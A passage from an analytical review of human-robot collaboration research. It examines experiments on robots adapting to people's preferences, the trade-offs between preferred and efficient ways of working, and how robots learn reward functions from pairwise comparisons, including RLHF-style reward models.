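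Natarajan and colleagues recruited 28 new people and analysed the results of 25. Each person played two rounds with the adaptive robot, two with a robot that followed the fixed rule from the first experiment, and two with an adaptive robot designed to minimise the score. Scores were significantly higher with the helpful adaptive robot than with either of the others (p < .001), and 17 of the 25 people liked it best.

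Here the robot learned part of the person's policy, π_H. Someone may refuse help because they like to be in charge, which is a preference, but also because they distrust the robot or have just used the sensor and know that it is wrong. The robot treats all these refusals alike. It may not need to know the reason to decide whether to step in, but in that case its success is weak evidence about the value of learning preferences.

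The improvement also may not have come from learning about the person, because the adaptive robot planned much further ahead than the fixed rule did. In simulations, the adaptive robot did better than a version that planned ahead without a model of the person, but the researchers didn't test that comparison on people. The participants were all from a university campus and had only two rounds with each robot, so their willingness to comply had little time to change.

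### Training with partners who behave like people

In the cooking game Overcooked, players try to deliver as many soups as they can in a fixed time, so the score measures how fast a team works. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* also tested its agents with 60 participants recruited online. Each person played in five kitchens, either with an agent trained with copies of itself or with one trained with a model of people. The agent trained with a model of people scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the remaining two. The overall difference was significant (p < .01).

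The model of people came from about 16 recorded games per kitchen. It imitated the pooled moves of many players, so it had no information about any particular partner's preferences. The agent seems to have benefited from learning how people in general behave.

The researchers' observations of play support this. In one kitchen, the agents trained with copies of themselves used only one of two pots, and would stand waiting for a soup while the person filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they would only go round in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The researchers report that people had no preference between the two directions. The agents wasted time because they were inflexible, and knowing more about their partners' preferences wouldn't have helped.

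Another possible explanation is that the agent simply encountered a wider range of situations in training because the human model behaved more randomly. The researchers think this is unlikely, since agents trained with a varied population of other agents should have had the same advantage but still did poorly with people.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* represents preferences more directly, as hidden rewards. In one game kitchen, onions are close by and tomatoes are far away, so onion soup is quicker to make, but a player might still want to make tomato soup. Agents that had trained only with partners who pursued the game's own score learned to make only onion soup. When their partner put tomatoes in a pot, they added onions, which produced a soup worth nothing.

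The researchers paired the agents with a program that always puts tomatoes in the pot. The agent that had trained with hidden preferences scored 278 on average, while three other agents scored between 16 and 23. Of all the Overcooked results, this comes closest to isolating the effect of a preference, because the partner behaved the same way throughout and did little except act on its preference. But the program never switches to onions. A person who saw onions going into every pot might, and then most of the difference would disappear.

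The results with people are less dramatic. Sixty volunteers were split into five groups, each playing in one of five kitchens. All the agents scored similarly in the two simplest kitchens. The agent with the hidden-preference training did better in two harder ones, and in one of these it scored 383 while the best of the others scored 324. In that kitchen, though, it also took an average of 5.6 soups per game from a middle pot that the other agents tended to ignore, compared with 2.0 or fewer for them. Using the spare pot helps whatever the partner prefers, so some of the higher score may not come from adapting to the person.

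In the kitchen with the distant tomatoes, the agent put a wrong ingredient into a partly filled pot an average of 0.21 times per game, compared with about 0.4 for the other agents. It was also the only agent that ever added tomatoes correctly. These counts show that it fitted in better with people who wanted tomato soup. The scores reported alongside them are for people who preferred onions, and with those people the agent scored no better than the others.

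The study's design also made it hard to see how preferences affect the score. In one stage, the volunteers could play however they liked, but they only ranked the agents by helpfulness. The scores come from a later stage, in which the researchers told the volunteers to score as high as possible, which gave them a good reason to ignore any preference about tomatoes.

A hidden reward isn't necessarily a preference, either. The researchers prove that for any fixed way of playing, even one that comes from habit or mistakes, there is some hidden reward under which a partner could play that way. A reward of zero for everything would be enough, since every way of playing is then equally good. Training with such partners prepares an agent for people who behave in many ways, but the agent doesn't learn which of their actions reflect what they want.

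*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) describes a test in which 40 people, recruited online, played six rounds, each with a different agent. The researchers chose the two most complex kitchens because they allow the most varied strategies. In one of them, players can choose between two dishes with different ingredients. The test compares ways of training an agent to work with strangers, but it doesn't compare an agent that knows what a player prefers with one that doesn't.

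### Adapting to what people said they wanted

*Human-Robot Cross-Training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013) is the oldest of these experiments and deals most directly with people's own preferences. In it, 36 people from MIT each worked with a robot arm on a simple job in which the person placed screws in three positions and the robot drilled them. Some people wanted to place every screw before the robot started drilling, while others wanted each one drilled before they placed the next. Participants described their preference in advance, and the researchers deliberately started the robot with a plan that clearly differed from it.

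Half of the participants then trained the robot in simulation by cross-training, a method that human teams use, in which partners swap roles. When the person placed screws and the robot drilled, the robot updated its estimate of what the person would do next. When the person drilled instead, the robot raised the reward for each drilling action the person chose. The robot therefore modeled what the person does separately from what the person wants it to do. Neither RAPIDDS nor the robot on the frozen lake makes this distinction. The other participants kept the same role throughout and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad.

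Afterwards, each person said what the robot should do at each point in the job. The cross-trained robots' plans matched these answers 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the other robots' plans (p < .01). People gave these answers after the training, so the match may partly reflect their coming to prefer the robot's way of working. Eight of the 36 had changed their preference by then.

Everyone then did the job with the real arm. Nikolaidis and Shah measured fluency only for the 20 people who wanted to place the next screw while the robot was drilling the previous one, because the measures depend on how someone prefers to work. These are the averages.

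| Measure | After cross-training | After rating the robot's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Both moving at once | 5.44 s | 3.18 s |
| Person idle | 7.19 s | 10.17 s |
| Robot idle | 4.61 s | 9.22 s |

All three differences are significant, though not by much (p = 0.02 for the first and 0.04 for the others). Nikolaidis and Shah describe the second as a 41% decrease in the person's idle time, but going from 10.17 to 7.19 seconds is a 29% decrease. The 41% figure is how much longer the other group waited.

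This is fairly good evidence that a robot can waste less of someone's time if it understands their preferences better. Some people waited because the robot hadn't learned what they wanted, but others waited because they weren't sure what it would do next. Cross-training helps with that uncertainty for a reason unrelated to preferences, which is that the people who swapped roles had practised the robot's job themselves. They also trusted the robot more, which may have made them more willing to move while it was moving.

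All 20 people also wanted to overlap their work with the robot's, which is a quick way to do this job, so a robot that learned to follow their preference would reduce the waiting. The result may not carry over to someone who wants to place all the screws first, because a robot that follows that preference has to stand idle until they finish.

Nikolaidis and Shah chose not to evaluate completion time because it depended largely on the strategy each person preferred. They also couldn't measure training time reliably, although cross-training seemed to take slightly longer. Both groups taught the robot their preferences, so the experiment compares two ways of learning. It had no group whose robot kept its original plan, which would have shown how much learning helped. *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* (Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues, 2015), a longer account, again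 compares cross-training with standard reinforcement learning.

More recent papers tend to treat the effect on efficiency as established. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025) write in *Improving through Interaction* that differences in how people prefer to reach a goal can significantly affect the efficiency of human-robot collaboration, and they cite two studies. In one, researchers adjusted an exoskeleton to reduce the energy people used to walk. This made walking more efficient, but the device adapted to the wearer's body, and the wearer's preferences may have been quite different. The other study is more relevant because it grouped assembly workers by their preferences. In Dennler and colleagues' own experiments, people taught one robot to hand over objects and another to make expressive gestures. These experiments examined how to make the teaching work well for people, not how fast they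 and the robot then worked together.

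## What happens when the preferred way is not the fastest way?

Nikolaidis and Shah measured waiting time for people who happened to prefer a quick way of doing the job. But a person may prefer a slower order, a share of the work that suits the team badly, or a partner who scores fewer points. In some experiments on such conflicts, people give up a say in the work so that the team does better, while in others they choose a slower arrangement because they like it more.

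### Letting the robot divide the work

In 2014, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues at MIT tested how much say workers should have over who does what (*Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*). They put each of 24 people in a team with a robot and a human assistant, who was one of the experimenters. The team assembled a Lego model from eight kits. They had to fetch and inspect each kit, then build it, for a total of 16 steps. The robot could only fetch, while the two people could do either step. Only one worker could use a station at a time, and the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

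Each participant did the job three times. They assigned all the steps in one run, picked only their own steps in another, and let the robot assign all the steps in a third. The robot always decided the order. The table gives the average times, and each total is the sum of the two averages.

| Who assigned the steps | Planning | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |
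| The participant chose their own, the robot the rest | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| The robot | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |

Teams assembled the model about 11% faster with the robot's plan than with the participant's. Most of the difference in total time comes from planning, though, and a factory that repeats a job many times might plan it only once. People's third run was on average 66 seconds faster than their first, so practice made about as much difference as the plan did. The researchers varied the order of the runs so that practice wouldn't favour one arrangement.

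In an experiment by Gombolay and colleagues, people were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks, and least willing if they had to assign them all themselves. The researchers had expected people to like sharing the decision best and having no say least. They conclude that people would rather be part of an efficient team than help schedule it. But the robot's plan also spared people about five minutes of comparing everyone's working times and writing out a list. They may have been glad to avoid that chore, and the experiment can't separate this from a wish for efficiency.

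Some participants disagreed. One wanted to pick the steps that were more fun, even if the job took slightly longer. Another wrote, "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." The researchers point out that the participants were students and young professionals, and that no robot was about to change their jobs. In the factory studies that Fant-Male and Pieters review, workers did want a say in who does what.

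People who chose only their own steps also tended to separate their work from the team's. Fourteen of the 24 gave themselves more self-contained work than the robot had given them, such as fetching a kit and then building it. Only nine did so when they planned for everybody. People doing self-contained work don't have to depend on others, but the researchers suspect that this preference could slow the team.

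### Getting the steps they like

The group then turned to preferences about the work itself. Gombolay, Huang and Shah (2015), in *Coordination of Human-Robot Teaming with Human Task Preferences*, asked 17 people whether they would rather fetch kits or build them. Everyone then did the Lego job three times. The robot gave them at most one step of the kind they disliked in one run, ignored their answer in another, and gave them at most one step of the kind they liked in a third. The researchers picked schedules that took about the same total time, so that differences in speed wouldn't affect people's opinions.

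At the end, people said they would most like to work again with a robot that followed their preferences, then with one that had no information about them, and least with one that went against them (p ≤ .001 for these differences). However, the questions described how each robot used the person's preferences, and few people are likely to ask for steps they dislike.

The ratings people gave right after each run are more informative, because nobody had told them how the runs differed. People felt that the robot liked them less when it went against their preferences than when it ignored those preferences (p = .048). But they also felt more strongly that it didn't understand their goals when it followed their preferences than when it went against them (also p = .048).

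The amount of work participants had may explain this odd result. They averaged 448 seconds of work when the robot went against their preferences, 373 when it followed them and 345 when it ignored them. Most people preferred building, but the assistant was usually better at it. Someone who did little building therefore did a lot of fetching, and was busier overall. Gombolay and colleagues suggest that people want to contribute, and that they may care less about getting their favourite steps if this makes the team less efficient.

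The experiment supports the first suggestion better than the second. The researchers write that following preferences decreased the team's efficiency, but they had matched the makespans and report no completion times. The clear difference was how busy the participant was.

*Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors* (Gombolay, Bair and colleagues, 2017) reports a preference experiment with exactly the same workload figures, so it is probably the same experiment and shouldn't count as a second confirmation. The paper also describes a new experiment, in which 18 people did the job four times. The robot gave them either only steps they liked or only steps they disliked, and kept them either about as busy as in a typical schedule or half as busy. The makespans were again about equal.

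People's opinions were affected by both how busy they were and whether they had the steps they liked. In the article's table of results, ratings were significantly better on 12 questions when people were busier and on 10 when they had the steps they liked, but the article's text swaps these two counts. A robot that saves someone's favourite steps for them but leaves them idle may therefore please them less than one that keeps them busy with steps they like less. The researchers add that workers with chronic fatigue might feel differently about being idle.

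When people were busy with steps they liked, they also agreed more strongly that the team had finished in the least time possible (p < .004). The researchers had held the makespan constant for each participant, so the experiment could show a change in perceived efficiency but not in speed. The result is a reason to distrust surveys in which people say a robot made their team faster, since enjoying the work may have led them to say so.

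### Knowing what the team is doing

If people are happy to let the robot plan, they may lose track of the work. The third experiment in the 2017 article tested this with 20 people, each working under one of the three arrangements from 2014. They had three minutes to study the schedule. After about 200 seconds of work, an experimenter stopped the job without warning and asked what each team member was doing, had done and would do next.

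The score is the number of mistakes. If the assistant is fetching one kit and the participant names another, that counts as two mistakes, one for giving the wrong answer and one for omitting the right one. When asked about current actions, people made 2.13 mistakes on average if the robot had assigned everything and 0.67 if they had chosen their own steps. People who had planned for the whole team made 1.00, which wasn't significantly different from either. When asked to list everything the team had done so far, people made 7.88 mistakes if the robot had planned and 3.38 if they had planned themselves.

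So the arrangement people liked best in 2014 was also the one in which they knew least about what was going on. That matters if the robot breaks down and someone has to take over. The experiment ended after people answered the questions, so it doesn't show that the less aware people would have handled a breakdown worse. Each group also had only six or seven people. Gombolay and colleagues recommend that the person keep the main say where they are likely to have to step in, and that the robot have it where they aren't.

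### Rejecting the partner with the best score

The largest of these studies used a computer game instead of a robot. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, analysed the choices of 287 people who each played with two of five software agents. The person and the agent each try to intercept targets, worth up to 15 points, that drift across a circular area. Only one of them can catch each target. They aim for the highest team score in a fixed time, so the score reflects how fast the pair works. Each person played with both agents with at most 5 targets at once and again with at most 15, and each time chose the agent they preferred.

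| Agent | What it does | Chosen with 5 targets | Chosen with 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Plans the best route for itself and ignores the person | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves alone any target the person is about to catch | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Does the same, and stays in the half of the area away from the person | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Does the same as Omit, but pauses before each new target | 50% | 54% |
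| Bottom-Feeder | Does the same as Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

With 5 targets, the Ignorant agent's teams scored best, and the Omit agent's teams were close behind. With 15, the Omit agent's teams scored slightly higher, but there was no clear evidence of a real difference. People rejected the Ignorant agent about four times in five, even though no other agent's teams clearly outscored its teams. A team that switched to the well-liked Omit agent would have lost little or nothing. In this game, preference and performance conflict sharply only if the designer considers the agent's own score alone.

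Mayer and colleagues then tested whether differences between the two agents on measures such as the person's score predicted which agent the person would choose. People preferred the agent whose score was closer to their own, while neither the person's score nor the agent's had a noteworthy effect by itself. They minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. When there were few targets, they also disliked an agent that caught targets they were already chasing.

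This fits the evidence from the Lego experiments that people want to do a real share of the work. But the gap in scores can't be the whole explanation, because all the objective measures together predicted only 62% of choices, and guessing would get about half right. People's ratings of the agents predicted more than 80%. However, they gave those ratings just before choosing, so it isn't surprising that someone who found an agent fun and easy to play with also picked it.

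None of the five agents learned the individual player's preferences. The Omit agent satisfied most people with a fixed rule, which was to leave alone the targets the person was heading for. Learning might still help with the rest, since even the favourite agents lost about a third of their comparisons. The best choice of agent also depended on the number of targets. The Bottom-Feeder agent was popular when targets were scarce, because it left the valuable ones to the person, but with 15 targets it spent time on ones that weren't worth catching.

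### Liking help that slows the work

In the game, choosing the agent that people liked barely hurt the team's performance. Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*, found a clearer conflict when 18 people built towers from toy bricks. Each tower had seven layers of four bricks, and people had 30 seconds to memorise the colours. The fourth brick for each layer was on the far side of the table. People built one tower alone. For another, a small wheeled robot would fetch a brick or name the next colour if they asked. For a third, the robot fetched bricks without being asked and told them when they made a mistake. An operator at a desk three metres away secretly controlled the robot, but people thought the robot was working by itself and the operator was only monitoring.

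People finished fastest when they worked alone (p < .001), and whether the robot waited for requests made no significant difference to their time. The researchers think people lost time waiting for the robot to move. Even so, 67% preferred the robot that helped without being asked, 28% preferred the one that waited for requests, and only one person preferred to work alone. On a seven-point scale, people rated the physical demand at 3.2 when alone and about 1.7 with either kind of help.

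Arreghini and colleagues conclude that people are willing to trade efficiency for less effort and a better interaction. That seems reasonable, but people may not have realised how much time they were giving up. They misjudged their own mistakes, for instance, thinking they had made 12 alone and 6 with the robot that waited for requests, when they had actually made 6 and 10. Each arrangement also had its own colour pattern, which may explain some of the differences. The survey asked which arrangement people preferred, but not how many seconds they would give up for it.

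The study builds on one by Baraglia and colleagues, in which people worked best with a robot that helped whenever it could, but most preferred to decide when it should help. Arreghini and colleagues attribute their different result partly to their harder task. That explanation would also fit the 2014 experiment, in which planning for three workers took a lot of effort. People may want control when it is easy to exercise and gladly give it up when it becomes a burden.

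### Doing what the person asks

When a preference slows the work down, the robot's simplest option is to follow it anyway. *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that comes close to this. The person does whatever they like, and the robot watches through a camera and picks something else to do. People can also tell the robot what they want in ordinary speech, which a large language model turns into numbers.

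The system multiplies several costs for each activity, and the robot starts with the one with the lowest total cost above zero. A cost of zero rules an activity out, for example because someone has already done it. If the person wants to do an activity themselves, it gets a preference cost of 100. If they want the robot to do it, the preference cost is 0.01, and if they haven't said, it is 1. Another cost is higher for objects near the person's hand, so the robot tends to take the ones that are harder for them to reach.

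Suppose a screwdriver half a metre from someone's hand and a wrench one metre away both have to go in a drawer. The distance costs are 1 for the screwdriver and 0.5 for the wrench, so the robot takes the wrench. If the person says they want to put the wrench away themselves, its cost rises to 50, and the robot takes the screwdriver. But once the screwdriver is in the drawer, the wrench is the only activity left with a cost above zero, so the robot will take it unless the person is already handling it or something else involved in the activity. The robot also steps in when someone does an activity incorrectly, because the activity's cost is also multiplied by 0.001, which outweighs the factor of 100 for wanting to do it themselves.

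None of these costs estimates how long the job will take. Merlo and colleagues conclude from an experiment with 14 people that the system can make collaboration intuitive and engaging without increasing perceived workload. This result is about people's experience, not speed.

There are good reasons to accept some delay. People may know things the robot doesn't, such as that their back hurts. Someone who decides what to do next probably has a better idea of what is going on. And if workers resent taking orders from a robot, they may work less well or stop using it, as one participant in the 2014 experiment predicted. The main reason not to accept delay is that some people don't want to make these decisions, and may find a robot that always waits for them a burden.

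### Following the person up to a limit

A robot can also follow people's preferences until the work suffers too much. The robot in *Human Leading or Following Preferences* (Noormohammadi-Asl, Fan and colleagues, 2024) does this with a person's preference for leading or following. The person and the robot can each choose their own tasks and assign tasks to the other. The robot keeps estimating how much the person wants to lead and how well they are doing, and adjusts its plan to both. If someone wants to lead but performs poorly, the robot takes the lead back.

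The robot has to update its estimates during the job, because someone who likes to lead may prefer to follow in a difficult part, and someone who has been working well may get tired. Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues tested the robot with 48 people on 144 tasks and concluded that the teams performed well and people viewed the robot favourably. In an earlier study by the same group, a robot that balanced its own plan with the person's could improve the team's performance without lowering people's opinion of the collaboration.

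A robot that takes the lead may not always improve the work. Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues cite a warehouse study in which productivity was higher when the person led and accuracy was higher when the robot did. But they also cite 6 River Systems, which argues that people work more slowly when they set their own pace. The company sells warehouse robots that direct people through their work, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

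Somebody also has to choose the limit. A strict limit lets people lead only while they do roughly what the robot would have done, while a loose one means that the robot rarely intervenes and the team may lose a lot of time. A worker who doesn't know the limit may also be confused when the robot suddenly starts giving instructions.

### Setting a price in seconds

Instead of a limit, the designer can give each preference a price. Gombolay and colleagues show how to do this in a schedule. The planner looks for the lowest value of

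z = α·g − (1 − α)·n

where n is the number of steps of the preferred kind that the person gets, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The term g can stand for any measure of the schedule, such as its makespan in seconds. One more preferred step then lowers z by 1 − α, and one more second raises it by α, so a preferred step is worth (1 − α)/α seconds.

With α = 0.1, each preferred step is worth 9 seconds. Suppose one schedule takes 520 seconds and includes two preferred steps, while another takes 540 seconds and includes five. The planner chooses the slower schedule, which has the lower score (49.5 against 50.2), because its three extra preferred steps are worth 27 seconds and it takes only 20 seconds longer. With α = 0.2, each preferred step is worth only 4 seconds, so the planner chooses the faster schedule.

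Stating how much extra time a preference is worth makes the compromise explicit, and people can argue about whether 9 seconds is too much. Users of mobile robots can similarly state how much extra travel time a rule about routes is worth. But Gombolay and colleagues found it difficult to choose a value of α that worked for a variety of people, so in their experiments they limited the number of steps of each kind instead. Such a limit is a hard constraint, which a schedule has to meet, while a preference weighed against time is a soft one.

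The experiments on Lego, towers and moving targets don't show how much extra time a person's preference is worth. To find out, a researcher could ask the same person whether they would still choose their favourite steps if the job took 10, 20 or 40 seconds longer. It isn't clear that the worker's answer should settle the matter, though. In a factory, the employer pays for the extra seconds and the worker puts up with the boring steps, so they may well disagree about how much extra time is acceptable.

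### Steering the person towards a faster way

Finally, the robot can try to change what the person does. Nikolaidis and colleagues have studied this as mutual adaptation, in which the robot guides people who are willing to change and follows those who aren't. This is difficult because the robot doesn't know in advance who is willing.

Suppose a worker's usual order takes 60 seconds per job, and another order takes 50. The robot starts the faster order to see if she joins in. If she does, she keeps to it from then on. If she doesn't, they have to sort out the confusion, and that job takes 70 seconds. Let a be the chance that she switches and N the number of jobs left, including this one. The attempt saves 10·N seconds with probability a and loses 10 seconds otherwise, so it is worthwhile on average if

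a > 1/(N + 1).

For a single job, she has to be more likely than not to switch, but with nine jobs left, a chance of just over one in ten is enough.

The robot can estimate a the way Natarajan and colleagues' robot estimated whether people would comply. The estimate starts at 1/2 and drops to 1/3 after one refusal and 1/4 after two. With ten jobs, the robot will try five times before it gives up on someone who never switches, and she will have lost 50 seconds. This calculation leaves out how annoying she would find the attempts. A robot that treats a preference purely as something to overcome could easily become a nuisance, even though each attempt looks worthwhile on average.

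People often go along with a robot, as they did in the table-turning study, but they may not prefer its way, though some people's preferences did change during cross-training. The robot also may not know why someone avoids the faster order. If the reason is a stiff shoulder, persuading her to switch could hurt her. It would be better for the robot to say that another order is faster and let her decide, because she would then know what it was trying to do and could explain why she disagreed.

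A short experiment may not show whether people will keep accepting the faster way. Someone who doesn't mind fetching kits for a quarter of an hour might object to doing nothing else for a month. Participants in the 2014 Lego experiment worked with the robot for a single 90-minute session, and Mayer and colleagues' whole experiment took 25 minutes. Gombolay and colleagues point out that factory workers might work with a robot every day for years, and may then have stronger preferences about which jobs they do.

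## How does a robot learn preferences by asking people to compare?

Gombolay and colleagues had trouble valuing a preferred step in seconds in a way that suited a variety of people. Asking each person for their own value is difficult because few people know how many seconds they would give up to keep a robot arm 30 centimetres further away. It is easier for them to look at two ways of doing the job and pick the better one, and the robot can work out the value from several such choices.

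### From a choice to an estimate

The designer starts by choosing *features*, which are measurable properties of a trajectory that people might care about, such as how long it takes and how close the arm comes to the person. The reward for a trajectory τ is usually a weighted sum of its features, R(τ) = ω₁φ₁(τ) + ω₂φ₂(τ) + …, where each φ is a feature and each ω is the weight a particular person gives it. Dennler and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because the features can be as complicated as the designer likes.

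Suppose the arm in the lamp job can bring a part in two ways. Plan A goes straight to the worker. Plan B takes 15 seconds longer and stays 0.3 metres further from her. Every extra 15 seconds reduces the reward by 1 unit, and every extra 0.3 metres of clearance adds w units, so B's reward exceeds A's by w − 1. For simplicity, suppose w is either 0 (she doesn't care about the distance) or 2 (she would accept up to 30 seconds of delay for it). The robot assigns each value a probability of 1/2.

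The robot shows her both plans, and she picks B. If people always chose the option with the higher reward, the robot would now know that w is 2. But people misjudge things, or stop paying attention. Most methods therefore use the *noisy-choice model*, which assumes that people usually, but not always, choose the better option:

P(B) = exp(β·R(B)) / [exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·[R(B) − R(A)]))

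In the Bradley-Terry model, which roboticists often call Boltzmann rationality, the probability that a person picks one plan over another depends only on the difference between the plans' rewards. If the plans are equally good, she picks each half the time, and she picks the better one more often as the difference grows.

The *rationality coefficient*, β, sets how reliably she picks the better plan. With β = 1, someone with w = 2 picks B with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73, and someone with w = 0 picks it with probability 0.27. By Bayes' rule, her choice of B raises the probability of w = 2 from 0.5 to

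(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73.

A second, independent choice of B raises the probability to 0.88. If she picks A the second time, it goes back to 0.5. If the robot repeats the question a minute later, her answer may not be independent, because she may just remember what she said before. Her second answer then adds very little information.

The robot's conclusions depend heavily on the value of β it assumes.

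| β | Probability of w = 2 after one choice of B | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (she picks at random) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.95 | More than 0.99 |

A robot that assumes too high a β becomes overconfident. If the true β is 1, her first choice points to the wrong w 27% of the time, and a robot that assumes β = 3 will then be 95% sure of the wrong answer. If the robot assumes too low a β, it wastes her time with unnecessary questions. A robot that assumes β = 1 is 95% sure after she chooses B three times in a row, but one that assumes β = 0.2 needs fifteen such choices.

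Doubling every reward and halving β gives exactly the same predictions, so the value of β means something only once the designer has fixed the scale of the rewards. Here, the time penalty sets that scale. Many papers therefore leave β out of the formula and use the size of the weights to represent how consistent someone is.

The robot can then plan with its estimate without being certain. After one choice of B, the average value of w is 2 × 0.73 = 1.46, so B scores 0.46 more than A and the arm takes the wider route. It would still reject a plan that took 30 seconds longer for the same clearance. If she had picked A, the average would be 0.54 and the arm would go straight to her. Compared with always taking the wide route, asking the question saves 15 seconds per part if the worker picks A and no time if she picks B.

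### Choosing the next question

The robot learns more from some pairs of plans than from others. It learns nothing about w from her choice if the two plans differ in time but keep the same distance from her. Plan C, which takes 30 seconds longer than A and stays 0.6 metres further from her, is a more useful alternative to A than B is. Its reward exceeds A's by 2w − 2, so if she chooses C once, the probability that w = 2 rises to 0.88, the same as if she had chosen B twice.

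In *active query selection*, the robot looks for useful pairs of trajectories to ask about. A well-known example is *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh and colleagues, 2017). *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning* (Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues, 2020) describes how the user repeatedly chooses between two trajectories and the software updates the weights of five features that the designer defined in advance. The method converged over 200 questions in simulation, and a study with ten people showed subjective improvements over 10 questions.

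A common way to score a possible question Q is by its information gain. Dennler and colleagues write this as

H(answer | Q, ω̂) − E[H(answer | Q, ω)]

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, ω̂ is the robot's best current estimate of the weights, and E is an average over all the weights it still considers possible. The first term is high when the robot can't predict the answer from its current estimate. The second is low when the person would find the choice easy, whatever her preferences are. So the robot should ask a question that it can't answer itself but that she can answer easily.

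People can also rank several trajectories at once. Dennler and colleagues treat a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks the best of the set, then the best of what remains, and so on. A ranking of three trajectories therefore counts as two choices.

### Are people's own rules worth the time?

Wilde and colleagues used comparisons to check rules that people had written themselves. The rules were for a mobile robot that carries material around a simulated factory, which the researchers based on a real one. On a map, users could draw roads, zones to avoid and zones with a speed limit. The robot looks for the path P with the lowest cost

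C(P) = t(P) + Σ wₖ·φₖ(P)

where t(P) is the travel time, φₖ(P) counts how many stretches of the path break rule k, and wₖ is a hidden weight in seconds. (Roads also carry a reward for following them in the right direction.) Suppose that the robot would need 85 seconds to obey a speed limit and 60 seconds to ignore it on one stretch. If the user picks the faster path, the rule is worth at most 25 seconds per stretch to them. If they pick the slower one, it is worth at least that much.

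This system treats every answer as certain, unlike the noisy-choice model, and permanently rules out all the weights that contradict it. In the clearance example, a single choice of B would eliminate w = 0. The system learns quickly this way, but one careless click can eliminate the correct weights.

At first, the robot obeys every rule. Each question then shows the best path so far and one alternative, with how long each takes and which rules it breaks. The system picks the journey on which the alternative would save the most time. It doesn't need to find the exact weights, because many weights lead to the same path.

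The researchers tested the system with 31 people, most of them from an engineering faculty. Each participant wrote between 10 and 38 rules and then answered up to 20 questions. All but one accepted at least one alternative path, and people chose the alternative in 44% of the questions. With the original rules, the planned journeys took on average 1.81 times as long as they would have with no rules. After the questions, they took 1.55 times as long (p < .01), a reduction of 14%. This estimate is cautious because the researchers used the strictest weights that still fitted each person's answers.

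Here, learning what people wanted did make the plans faster, but these are planned times for a robot travelling alone, compared with those for a robot that obeys every rule however much time that adds. The users also seem to have learned how much time their rules added, and almost half of them wanted to change the rules during the questions. A map showing the time each rule added might have achieved some of the same savings without any preference learning, but no group in the study worked this way.

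The savings also had a drawback. People find it harder to predict a robot that may break rules, because it has more options at each point. The researchers measured these options as a share of what the robot would have with no rules, and the share rose from 0.88 to 0.91. The average change is small, but someone who walks through the factory might have drawn a road precisely so they would know where to expect the robot.

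### From features to neural networks

The designer's hand-picked features work only if they cover everything people care about. Suppose the worker dislikes having the arm point a screwdriver at her. If no feature records which way the screwdriver points, the robot can't learn to turn it round, however many comparisons she makes.

Many researchers now replace the weighted sum with a neural network, following *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano and colleagues (2017). The network takes in a state and an action and outputs a reward. People compare two short segments of behaviour, and the software adds up the network's rewards for each segment. It then adjusts the network to reduce the error

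−log σ(R̂(chosen) − R̂(rejected))

where R̂ is a segment's total and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which is the noisy-choice model with β = 1. If the network gives the chosen segment 1 unit more than the other, the error is 0.31. If it gives it 1 unit less, the error is 1.31. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains a policy to earn as much of this reward as possible, and people compare segments of the new policy's behaviour.

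A network needs many more comparisons than a weighted sum does. The clearance example has one unknown number, but two network layers of 256 units each, a common size, have 65,536 connection weights between them. This count exaggerates the difficulty because many different settings of the weights give nearly the same rewards. Still, each choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, and the network has to learn from these choices that distance matters before it can learn how much. The policy also changes as it learns and reaches situations that earlier comparisons didn't cover, so people have to keep providing more.

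*PAWS* (Taranovic, Celik and colleagues, 2026) explains that comparing segments also leaves the reward of each step undetermined. A network that scores three steps as 3, 0 and 0 gives the segment the same total as one that scores them 1, 1 and 1. Both networks fit the person's choices equally well, but most algorithms then use the scores of single steps to train the policy. With the first network, the robot would learn that only the first step was worth doing.

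PAWS avoids this by scoring whole segments. It trains the policy to imitate the segments in its data, giving exponentially more weight to those with higher scores. The scores represent how good each action is compared with the alternatives, not the reward collected. Taranovic and colleagues report that PAWS consistently outperformed existing methods on simulated manipulation and movement tasks. Their labels came from software with access to measures such as the true reward.

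Researchers often use simulated labels because training requires so many comparisons. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) follows a standard schedule for simulated robot arms, with 50 comparisons after every 5,000 training steps and 5,000 in total. A program called a scripted teacher answers each comparison by checking which segment has the higher true reward in the simulator.

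The scripted teacher's reward is usually for completing the task, such as opening a door. In the lamp formula, this reward would include g, which records whether the lamp is finished, but not m, which records the order the worker likes. So a high success rate in these experiments shows that a robot can learn a task goal from comparisons, but not that it can learn how a particular person wants the task done.

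### Getting more from each comparison

Choosing better pairs can reduce the number of comparisons a robot needs. *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) selects pairs of segments in which the arm clearly moves, and in a different direction in each. It also gives the policy extra reward for visiting states that are common in preferred segments but that the policy has rarely reached.

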